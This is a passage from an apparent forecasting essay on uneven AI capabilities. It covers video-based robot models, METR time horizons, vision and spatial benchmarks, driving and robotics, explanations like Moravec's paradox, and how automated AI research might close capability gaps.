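| V-JEPA Policy | V-JEPA encoder | No | 79.3 |
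| StarVLA | Vision-language model | No | 74.1 |
| OpenWAM-α | Video model | Yes | 69.2 |
| Fast-WAM | Video model | No | 51.5 |

The two figures for π0.5 come from different papers, so differences of a few points mean little. The type of core predicts the ranking poorly. ABot-M0.5 and OpenWAM-α both predict future video, but ABot-M0.5 had trained on much more varied recordings of single-armed robots, like the one in the test. Wang and colleagues think this explains much of its lead. ImageWAM predicts a single edited picture of the future instead of a whole video. *ImageWAM* (2026) reports that this core also beat standard visual and vision-language ones when the part that produces movements was similar.

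Zhang and colleagues also swapped the encoder while keeping the rest of the policy and its training the same. Encoders trained in other ways gave success rates from 46.4% to 68.6% on LIBERO-Plus. The Wan video generator's encoder, which compresses frames so that the generator can reconstruct them, scored lowest. How the encoder was trained therefore mattered a great deal, at least in unfamiliar conditions. The same Wan encoder did well under familiar conditions in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

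Language may still account for part of the gain from the extra videos. The success rate rose most on tests with reworded instructions, from 64.9% to 94.6%, probably because the videos came with so many different instructions. It also rose by 12 points on tests where the robot started in a different position, which the variety of instructions can't easily explain.

On a real two-armed robot, the extra videos raised average success on two tasks from 45% to 80%. But PRTS, a 5-billion-parameter model previously trained on robot movements, reached 97.5%. Recordings of movements are evidently still very valuable, and nobody has shown that video alone can make up for a lack of them.

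Developers haven't settled on one approach. *Rho* (2026) describes a robot model whose team chose a vision-language core partly because there were few controlled comparisons, though they expect to try video cores later. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found that video-based models often made more progress towards the right object and bumped into other things less, even when success rates didn't reflect this. It examined finished models in simulation, so it can't establish whether predicting the future caused the difference.

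### What would close the gap or point to a limit

DreamZero, OpenWAM-α and V-JEPA Policy remove the language backbone but still read their instructions through a language-trained encoder, and the first two also start from generators that learned from captions. These experiments show that a robot can handle short tasks without a large language model at its core. This is stronger evidence against the sufficiency claim than for the data-gap claim, because the skills that video added were mostly physical.

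Longer tasks are harder for DreamZero because its memory covers only about six seconds. Ye and colleagues say that tasks with many stages will require either a much longer memory or a separate planner. If that planner is a language model, as it usually is today, the system will have learned its movements from video and its reasoning from text.

The data-gap claim would be much stronger if a robot model with no language-trained parts kept improving at unfamiliar tasks as researchers added uncaptioned video and held the robot recordings fixed. Some tasks would have to require planning, such as finding a tool before starting a repair, because success at grasping new objects wouldn't be enough. Researchers could set the tasks with pictures or demonstrations instead of words. A fair test that swapped one type of core for the other would also help. Both cores would have to be intact, and each would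 need the same robot recordings and enough training.

Forecasters would need to distinguish between a model that needs much more video to plan well and one whose planning more video can't improve. If a model trained without language needed 50 times as much video to reach the same score as one trained with it, they could estimate when that much training would become affordable. If the model's planning stopped improving over several tenfold increases in video, while its predictions of movement kept getting better, more data of the same kind probably wouldn't help its planning. Researchers could then compare the effects of adding a small amount of text and an equal amount of new robot experience. If only the text improved planning, that would be strong evidence that language supplies something video can't easily replace.

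## Where AI's abilities are uneven today

To predict how long a capability gap will last, a forecaster needs to know how large it is now. Many of the best-known measurements describe models that developers have since replaced. AI is strongest in software, where researchers can measure its ability by how many hours a person would need to do the same tasks.

### Software tasks measured in human time

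METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long a model can work unattended. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

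METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. In METR's original tests, *β* averaged about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8.

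*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the slope were still 0.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about five and a half hours.

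The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

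The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans adds more difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

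A bigger problem for forecasters is that most real work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and a definite test of success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published about research work inside the companies. For the same models, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His numbers imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The comparison is rough because he estimated the models' METR horizons from an index of other benchmarks. Critics also objected that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which would make AI look less capable than it is. But even if his ratios were several times too high, a forecaster would be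 badly wrong to assume that AI can handle ordinary research jobs 27 hours long.

### Pictures that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests AI on tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The team kept a question only if at least one leading model had got it wrong and at least three out of four people had got it right. They wrote three close variants of each, which made 544 questions in 136 families of four. About 58% of the questions include a picture, and the models had to answer without tools.

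The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% on a stricter score, which counts a family of four questions only if the model answers each one correctly on all four tries. Some drop is inevitable when a model has to be right sixteen times in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time, and would have passed about 70% of the families if its mistakes had been spread at random. It passed 92.4% because most of its mistakes were on a few questions that it got wrong every time.

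The table gives the strict score for six of the 18 models, as a percentage of families.

| Model | Maths and symbols | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 96.0 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 73.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 74.3 | 62.4 |
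| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 93.3 | 83.7 | 62.4 | 47.9 |

Most of these models are weakest at vision, but some are much weaker than others. Gemini 4 Hydrogen is almost as good as GPT-6.2 Astra at maths but fails about five times as many of the vision families. The weakness can also shrink quickly. GPT-6 Astra failed 26% of the vision families, and its successor failed 10%.

Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is less striking given that more than half of the questions had pictures. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. An AI model sorted the errors into types, and a second model chose the same type 84% of the time.

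Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on maths and symbols, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. If a model fails to detect a mug in a picture, reasoning for longer about the mugs it did detect can't recover the missing one. This fits the earlier training experiments, in which training on text reasoning improved performance on pictures only when the model could already read them.

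The exam shows that people and models find different things hard. Across all the questions the team tried out, including those it later dropped, people did best on vision and worst on maths, and the models' order was the reverse. The exam doesn't show that people are better than AI at easy questions overall. On the first question of each family, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores. Nobody asked people the same question repeatedly, so their consistency is unknown.

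### Early visual skills and spatial reasoning

Children can follow a moving object or match two shapes before they can say much. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) tested such skills with 388 questions that need little language. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for adults, and in a pilot study it was well behind six-year-olds. Gemini got 13% right on tasks that involved following a line through a tangle of other lines, while adults got 90%.

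Google has since replaced that model several times, so these scores only show what AI could do at the start of the year. A more current test of spatial skill is Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, in which a model draws an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs of its interior. The score depends on how well the plan shows which rooms connect, with 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect plan. By October 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 0.586, the same as people, so it would be wrong to forecast that AI is far behind people at every spatial task.

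Specialised images are still difficult for AI models. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a November test with 161 questions about scientific images, Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 64%. The models could write programs to measure an image instead of judging it by eye, and either approach could work. More inspection didn't reliably raise scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) covers longer jobs, such as writing a report from architectural drawings or medical scans. Claude Fable 5.2 came first, meeting 57% of the harder marking criteria. Neither result can establish a capability gap without a human score for comparison, because the questions may be hard for people too.

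Poor questions can also create the appearance of a gap. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, reports that many apparent failures to see in a trial version came from questions that were too vague. But bad tests don't explain every perceptual failure. *StateSight* (2026) asks models to reconstruct spatial arrangements, and gave 30 adults the same kind of problem. The models' most common error was misreading the picture, followed by faulty reasoning.

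### How other kinds of work compared in 2025

METR's widest comparison across domains, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind.

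Many of these estimates were rough, because METR often had only a model's overall score and had to assume how steeply success fell with task length. For some benchmarks it also had to guess how long the tasks would take people. Domains that differ by a factor of 50 are probably ranked correctly, but domains that are closer together may not be.

Poor vision could explain only part of the lag in computer use. In the OSWorld test, models work from screenshots, and the OSWorld paper traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But models were also far behind on WebArena, where they can read a web page's structure as text instead of finding buttons in a picture.

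METR found no meaningful time horizon for video tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, got 82% of questions right on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that longer videos are not much harder because a question about an hour of footage may need no more steps than one about a minute of it. A long programming job, in contrast, usually has many steps that depend on one another. The length of a visual task is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be for AI.

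### Computer use and games since then

Computer use has improved much faster than a two-year lag might suggest. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 75% on a revised version of OSWorld, slightly above the 72% that people scored on the original. The gap on this benchmark has closed, but most of the tasks are short, so this doesn't mean that AI could take over a day of office work.

Part of the improvement may have come from coding. Epoch AI found in *What Does OSWorld Tell Us About AI's Ability to Use Computers?* (2025) that a model could complete about 15% of the tasks by typing commands, without looking at the screen, and could do much of the work for another 30% by writing Python scripts. A model that has trouble clicking on a small menu can often edit the file directly, so a language model can avoid some of the visual work in a way a robot can't.

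AI has improved just as fast at games. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, within a year of the test's release. The games' screens are coloured grids that a program can turn into rows of numbers, so a model can play them through text alone.

Epoch AI tests whether models improve with practice by having them play *Earthborne Rangers*, an adventure card game. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games, by almost as much as people do. The cards consist largely of written rules and events, which suits a language model. The result is good evidence that models can learn a complicated new task as they go, but little evidence about games that require quick reactions to moving images.

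### Driving and handling objects

Physical skills have improved more slowly on the few measures available. In METR's comparison, the horizon of Tesla's driving software was doubling about once every 20 months, which means it grew by about half in a year. The horizon for software tasks grows tenfold in the same time. METR measured driving differently, by how long the car goes between failures, so only the growth rates are comparable.

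In some places, however, AI drives at least as safely as people. Waymo runs taxis without drivers in several American cities. In 2025 its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with the record of human drivers in the same areas and found that the driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company chose the areas, and its cars rely on detailed maps and expensive sensors, so the result doesn't show that they could drive anywhere a person can. LeCun's complaint that no car drives itself everywhere is still fair.

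Robots are further behind. Few robot tests report a human score, presumably because people would get nearly everything right. Butter-Bench, which Andon Labs published in October 2025, is an exception. Language models directed a robot vacuum cleaner through office errands, such as finding a package that contained butter and delivering it. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot completed 95%. The tasks required no delicate hand movements, so the shortfall came more from weak planning and spatial sense than from poor dexterity. Those models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better, given the improvement on floor plans.

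Tests of robot arms show that performance depends heavily on practice. The robot model PRTS almost always succeeded at two tasks it had trained for, while NVIDIA's DreamZero completed well under half of the steps in tasks that were missing from its training recordings. The robots and tasks differed, so the comparison can't show exactly how much practice helps. But most people could manage nearly all of DreamZero's tasks, such as ironing, with little or no instruction, so the gap between robots and people is probably much wider on unfamiliar physical tasks than on practised ones.

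### Whether text marks the boundary

Much of this fits a pattern in which AI is strong at tasks that can be put into text and weaker at tasks that can't. AI is much further along in software than in robotics, and computer use improved when models could do part of the work in code. The vision scores in Humanity's First Exam mostly fit the pattern too.

Gemini 3 Pro failed half of BabyVision but scored 92.8% on MMMU, a test of university-level problems with images. This contrast supports the division more than it undermines it, because MMMU is partly a text test. It depends heavily on knowledge, and Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model got 42.9% of it right without seeing any images.

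Image recognition is a better counterexample. In 2015 a neural network from Microsoft had a slightly lower error rate than the estimated rate for people on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The network had no language training beyond the category labels. Protein design, which people can't do by eye or by hand, is another counterexample. In 2023 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington introduced RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins by diffusion, the method behind most image generators. It learned from the structures of known proteins, not from text, and laboratory tests confirmed that some of its designs attached to their targets as intended.

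Each of these systems excels at one task, as AlphaZero does at chess. They show that AI doesn't need language training to surpass people at a task that isn't in text, provided there are enough examples and a clear measure of success. They are much weaker evidence about general reasoning, because neither could take on a different kind of problem. On the floor plans, by contrast, the model that matched people was a general one with language training, even though the task depended on working out a space from photographs.

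AI's abilities are also uneven within text-based work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly on the tasks in METR's November update that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, an almost purely verbal task.

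Results are similar for ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, whose work is mostly writing, data and code. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two rank at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

Models still misread some simply worded questions. In 8% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail the researchers had changed. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model overall, scored slightly lower on reasoning and language than on vision, but that difference could be chance because there were only 18 families of language questions. Across the exam, its strict score was 8 points lower on question families with pictures than on text-only ones, and pictures still account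 for most of its failures.

Progress is also uneven among text tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where a program can check the answer. AI is better at writing the code to run an evaluation than at designing the evaluation, a difference that a forecaster could not have predicted just from knowing that both tasks are in text.

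## What each view predicts AI will master next

Some people who think reasoning comes from language also expect AI to stay weak at seeing and handling things. The necessity claim gives them no reason to, because developers can give language training to any system they build. An argument for a lasting gap needs more steps:

1. No system will reason generally without language training.
2. Developers can include language training in any system.
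3. So the need for language training doesn't stop a system that sees or acts from reasoning generally.
4. Some visual or physical tasks also require something that language training, joined to sensors and tools, doesn't provide.
5. Developers will take a long time to provide it.

If steps 4 and 5 are true, the gap will last whether or not the necessity claim, step 1, is true. Forecasters should care about the sufficiency claim, because that is the claim step 4 denies. For example, a robot might follow a recipe perfectly and still tear the pastry, because nothing in its training recorded how dough feels. More language training wouldn't help, whether or not the robot could have learned to reason from video instead.

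Step 2 could fail if language training interfered with other learning. Models trained on a lot of text before any pictures seem to make less use of the pictures, and a large language model may be too slow to control a robot's hand. But developers can train on text and pictures together from the start, or use a language model to plan while a smaller, faster network controls the motors.

The data-gap claim doesn't imply a lasting gap either. If video can also teach reasoning, developers have another way to reach visual and physical tasks, so gaps should close sooner. People probably associate this claim with long gaps because LeCun and Spiegel also believe that text leaves out what physical work requires, and that separate belief does predict a gap.

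### Predictions for five kinds of work

The table lists what each position implies. The data-gap column is based on the assumption that text isn't sufficient. If it were, other data would be useful but not essential. Most of the entries are inferences from the defenders' arguments, because few defenders have made predictions this specific.

| | Necessity claim alone | Sufficiency claim | Data-gap claim | LeCun's view |
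|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video models | Reason only if language enters their training somewhere | Plan better as the language models directing them improve | Reason better with more video, even without captions | Make better pictures but reason little better |
| Spatial tasks | No lasting gap | Follow soon after text tasks | Improve mainly with visual training | Stay unreliable in unfamiliar scenes |
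| Computer use | No lasting gap | Stays close behind software | Improves with recordings of screens | Works best where code can replace clicking |
| Robotics | No lasting gap | Improves as language models do, with few robot recordings | Lags until there is enough video and robot experience | Improves slowly at new chores until world models are better |
| Laboratory work | No lasting gap | Robots soon carry out the experiments that models plan | Handling lags until there are enough recordings of it | Planning comes long before handling |
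| What would count against it | A system without language training that solves many new kinds of problem | Years of better reasoning in text with hardly any progress on unfamiliar chores | Planning that stops improving despite far more uncaptioned video | A robot built on a language model that reliably tidies unfamiliar homes |

Laboratory work is the most varied of the five. A biologist plans an experiment in words and figures, reads microscope images, moves tiny amounts of liquid between tubes and waits for cells to grow. The positions lead to different predictions about reading images and handling liquids, but none provides a way to shorten the time cells take to grow.

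People could also do the physical work for AI. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a first stage of physical automation in which AI directs human workers, before robots replace them. If that worked in laboratories, AI could run experiments well before robots could handle the equipment.

In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, George Hotz (writing as geohot, 2026) suspects that the forecasters he criticises would struggle to change a bicycle tyre even with a superintelligent ChatGPT to help. If he is right, words can't convey some skills even to a person who reasons well and has working hands, which would count against the sufficiency claim. But plenty of people have changed a tyre by following instructions, so his example suggests only that the forecasters would be slow.

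### How long a lag lasts

If AI's abilities in two domains grow exponentially at the same rate, the time between them is

lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio)

where the ratio compares the longest tasks AI can do in each domain. METR's time horizons for software double about every 3.6 months. Suppose AI can do software tasks that take people 32 hours but only 30-minute tasks in some other domain, which is a 64-fold difference. Sixty-four is six doublings. If the other domain also doubles every 3.6 months, it is 6 × 3.6 = 21.6 months behind.

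After two years at that rate, AI could do software tasks that take about 3,250 hours and tasks in the other domain that take 51 hours. The ratio would still be 64, but AI could do jobs longer than a working week in both domains.

Now suppose the other domain's horizon doubles only once a year. In two years it grows 4-fold, to two-hour tasks, while the software horizon grows about 102-fold. The ratio between them rises from 64 to roughly 1,600. The other domain would take six years from today to reach software's present level.

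The 64-fold difference and the yearly rate are assumptions. The difference is within the range that METR estimated for computer use in 2025, but the yearly rate is harder to check. *The Industrial Explosion* guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, but efficiency isn't the same as the length of task a robot can do.

The calculation shows that a forecaster should worry more about growth rates than about the present size of a gap. If both domains double every 3.6 months, shrinking the gap from 64-fold to 16-fold would shorten the lag by only 7.2 months. Each tenfold increase in the gap adds about a year to the lag. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude, so some tasks could trail others by several years even if all improved equally fast.

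Forecasts of capability gaps depend most on growth rates in the domains where AI lags, and those rates are the least certain. Computer use was the only domain with short horizons in METR's 2025 comparison, so METR couldn't tell whether trailing domains generally catch up or stagnate. METR also warned that people tend to build benchmarks from tasks that are cheap to run and score, and perhaps in areas where they expect progress soon. The main skills of managers and nurses hardly appear in the benchmarks it used. Published growth rates may therefore overstate how fast AI is improving at work that benchmarks don't cover.

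Slow progress can also speed up. Levine told Patel in 2025 that the date to watch is when robots become useful enough for people to put them to work, because they can then learn from that work. He hoped this would happen within a year or two. If he is right, the yearly doubling in the example might hold only until robots are in wide use.

### Other explanations for the order of progress

Something other than language may determine which tasks AI masters first. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in the 1980s that computers could play draughts like an adult but lacked the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He thought this was because evolution has had much longer to perfect seeing and moving than abstract thought.

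In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, argues that a skill is hard to automate when it is old in evolutionary terms and also mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Age alone isn't enough, because basic communication is old too, and computers exchange information far faster than people do. When a skill mattered that much, evolution will have pushed nearly everyone close to the same high standard, which makes the skill look easy. Erdil suggests comparing typical people with the best people after equal training. A great mathematician may be ten times as productive as an ordinary one, but most people walk about equally well, so mathematics should be easier to automate than walking.

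In December 2024 Erdil predicted that AI would automate much of research, software, fiction, music and senior management before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He didn't include teachers and pharmacists in the later group because their work, though also done in person, needs little dexterity. Progress in mathematics and software since then fits his prediction, but it also fits the language explanation, because both kinds of work are done in text.

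Others doubt that the paradox predicts anything. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan found that nobody had tested it, and he thinks it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. *Moravec's Paradox comes from the availability heuristic* argues that what is hard for people is poorly correlated with what is hard for computers, rather than opposite to it. Humanity's First Exam did find that people were best at vision and models at maths, but it was designed to have questions that are easy for people and hard for AI.

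Another possibility is that AI advances fastest where a computer can check the answer. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) thinks this explains the speed of progress in mathematics. He concedes that AI has been much better at settling well-defined questions than at coming up with new theories. He expects AI research to follow the same pattern, because developers mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can measure both.

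Developers can also pay to make a task checkable. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes companies that hire an expert in, for instance, cross-border buyouts to design a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI developers buy these simulations by the thousand for reinforcement learning. On this account, the order of progress will depend partly on which industries are worth the expense.

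The amount of training data may matter more than either. Erdil expects early automation of tasks where AI can train on far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime. Text is the obvious case, so the predictions often match those of the language explanation, but this explanation also covers game positions and protein structures.

The harm a mistake can do may also affect what AI masters next. Levine told Patel that nobody would let a small child learn to drive alone, but many parents would let one try washing the dishes. A robot can learn from dropping a plate without doing the serious harm a car does when it hits someone. Levine thinks this makes household work easier to start on than driving, although he considers handling objects a much harder problem in other ways.

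### Tasks on which the explanations disagree

Most tasks don't help us choose between these explanations. For example, all the explanations suggest that AI should master programming before surgery. The next table shows some tasks on which they differ. "Early" and "late" are rough judgements, and a defender of any explanation could dispute a few of them.

| Task | Language | Evolution | Ease of checking | Data | Cost of mistakes |
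|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking good new questions in mathematics | Early | Early | Late | Late | Early |
| Running a large company | Early | Early | Late | Late | Late |
| Designing proteins | Late | Early | Late | Early | Early |
| Driving | Late | Late | Early | Early | Late |
| Folding laundry | Late | Late | Early | Late | Early |
| Playing an unfamiliar action game | Late | Late | Early | Early | Early |

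AI can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions. Both activities take place in words and symbols, so language can't explain the difference. Ease of checking can explain it, and so can the amount of training data, since published mathematics contains many more proofs than records of how someone thought of a good question.

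Driving counts against the idea that being able to make mistakes safely matters most. Driverless taxis already operate in several cities, while household robots still struggle with unfamiliar chores. A likely reason is that car companies can collect driving data from vehicles people already use. This doesn't refute Levine, who claims only that household work is easier to *start* on, but it suggests that a shortage of data can outweigh the advantage of low-stakes mistakes.

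Laundry will be a useful test, since a badly folded shirt is easy to spot and refold. Erdil told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that he expects robots to do simple physical tasks like this at roughly human speed in 2027. He also expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop. If he is right about both, AI will have mastered some quick, visual and physical tasks before work that is harder to check, such as management. That order would be hard to explain by language training or by Erdil's own version of Moravec's paradox.

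The data explanation best predicts the tasks whose outcomes are known, correctly placing driving and protein design early and mathematical questions late. But three cases are few, and it is easy to say after the fact that there must have been enough data. The language explanation may get so many other tasks right only because developers had more text than any other kind of data.

Any explanation based on today's methods could also fail when the methods change. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites a 2013 forecast in which the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne assumed that programmers would have to plan for every contingency in advance. That assumption soon proved wrong because modern AI learns from examples instead.

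### What automated AI research could change

AI might speed up AI research and so close the remaining gaps much faster than present trends suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects this. In his debate with Erdil, he said that once AI fully automates AI research, limitations such as its need for huge amounts of data will "melt away relatively quickly". If robots lag because recordings are scarce, a method that learns from fewer recordings would help robotics more than software.

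Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything. He says it can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. He argues, however, that methods developed for one task tend to work for others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most language models, for translation, but it also works well for generating images. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, which should make AI better at nearly everything.

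If automated research made progress ten times as fast in both domains of the earlier example, the lag would shrink from 21.6 months to about two. But if it sped up only software, the domain that doubles once a year would still need six years to reach software's present level, and the ratio between them would grow enormously. The future gap therefore depends on whether faster AI research also speeds up learning about the physical world.

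Critics argue that collecting data from the world takes time no matter how good the researchers are. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains that people with long timelines often accept that AI will soon automate AI research, but doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to an expert in everything, because it may require data from outside AI research. Tadepalli finds such a delay plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

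Patel answers that data has improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter it and generate artificial examples, and that AI could do this work too. That is a good answer for text, where most of the raw material already exists, but it is less convincing for touch, because filtering cannot recover forces that nobody recorded. Simulation could supply some of the missing data if it is accurate enough.

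The time needed to collect physical data depends on the number of robots. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot model needs 10 million hours of practice before it can work in unfamiliar homes, and that each robot practises for 20 hours a day. A hundred robots would take almost 14 years, but 10,000 would take 50 days. If automated research produced a method that needed only a hundredth as much practice, the hundred robots could also finish in 50 days. Kokotajlo in effect expects better methods to make up for the shortage of robots, while many sceptics doubt that they can.

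Companies can't copy robots as they copy software. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) imagine robots suddenly becoming able to do most manual work, and point out that someone would still have to manufacture them for a market in which billions of people do physical jobs. A shortage of robots would delay their use, and it can also prolong the gap in what they are able to do, because a small fleet collects experience slowly.

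Hardware experiments are also slow. geohot notes that a chip takes three months to make and that cheap shipping from China takes three weeks. A design that needed ten rounds of chips, each based on tests of the last, would take two and a half years even if the designer never made a mistake. A very good designer might need fewer rounds or simulate some of them, so greater intelligence could still save a lot of time, but it couldn't reduce the time to zero.

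### How forecasters treat visual and physical tasks

The best-known short timelines are mainly about office work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, AI Futures Project, November 2026). They define this as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

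White-collar work includes reading diagrams and using a computer, so the forecast implies that many gaps in AI's visual abilities will close very soon. It implies much less about physical work such as plumbing. The group's usual model also has little direct connection with seeing or moving. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses coding time horizons, the speed-up AI gives to software engineers, and revenue to estimate when AI will automate coding. These are reasonable guides to programming, but robots could remain bad at handling objects for years without affecting any of them, except perhaps revenue.

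In November the group's main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Tadepalli doubts that AI accounts for that much of the speedup and thinks extra computing power for experiments may matter about as much. He also calculates from a survey of OpenAI's researchers that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast, whereas he had earlier assumed a factor of seven for Anthropic. If he is right, automated research will take longer to help in any domain where AI lags, whatever the answer about physical data.

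Researchers at Epoch AI tend to treat progress in AI and progress in the physical world as separate questions. Their newsletter *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) considers it quite plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but notes that almost nobody works out how long it would then take to build particular technologies. It proposes choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AI can do, and estimating the time and resources needed. It mentions one such analysis, by Damon Binder, in which an economy with abundant robot labour could double its solar power in a matter of weeks. Binder's analysis is a reason to expect fast physical progress after robots can do the work, but it doesn't show how soon they will be able to.

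Forecasters disagree most about the physical world. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, writes in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) that she suspects many people who aren't very worried about AI expect human-level systems soon but think they will transform the real world slowly. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss AI that could run its own factories, mines and robots without human help, which she thinks is nearly imminent and he thinks might never happen.

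According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil once expected that AI wouldn't push American economic growth above 5% a year until 2055–2060, partly because it was improving slowly at routine physical tasks. His median forecast for full automation is now 2040. Full automation should be harder to reach than 5% growth, so he evidently expects faster progress than he did before. He still gives AI only about a 20% chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

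In 2025, when Patel pressed him for a date, Levine said five years was a good median estimate for a robot that could run a household by itself. He has a robotics company to promote, and he admitted that the date depends on solving some open research problems. His estimate implies capable household robots by about 2030, only about three years after the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher.

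The recent record favours people who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting world events, had been the most pessimistic, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when the leaders said something would happen in six months, six to 18 months would have been a good guess. This record is a reason not to assume that today's capability gaps will last. It is weaker evidence about robots, because Todd's own forecast relied on larger-scale pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for agents, none of which depends on how quickly people can build robots or collect data on touch.
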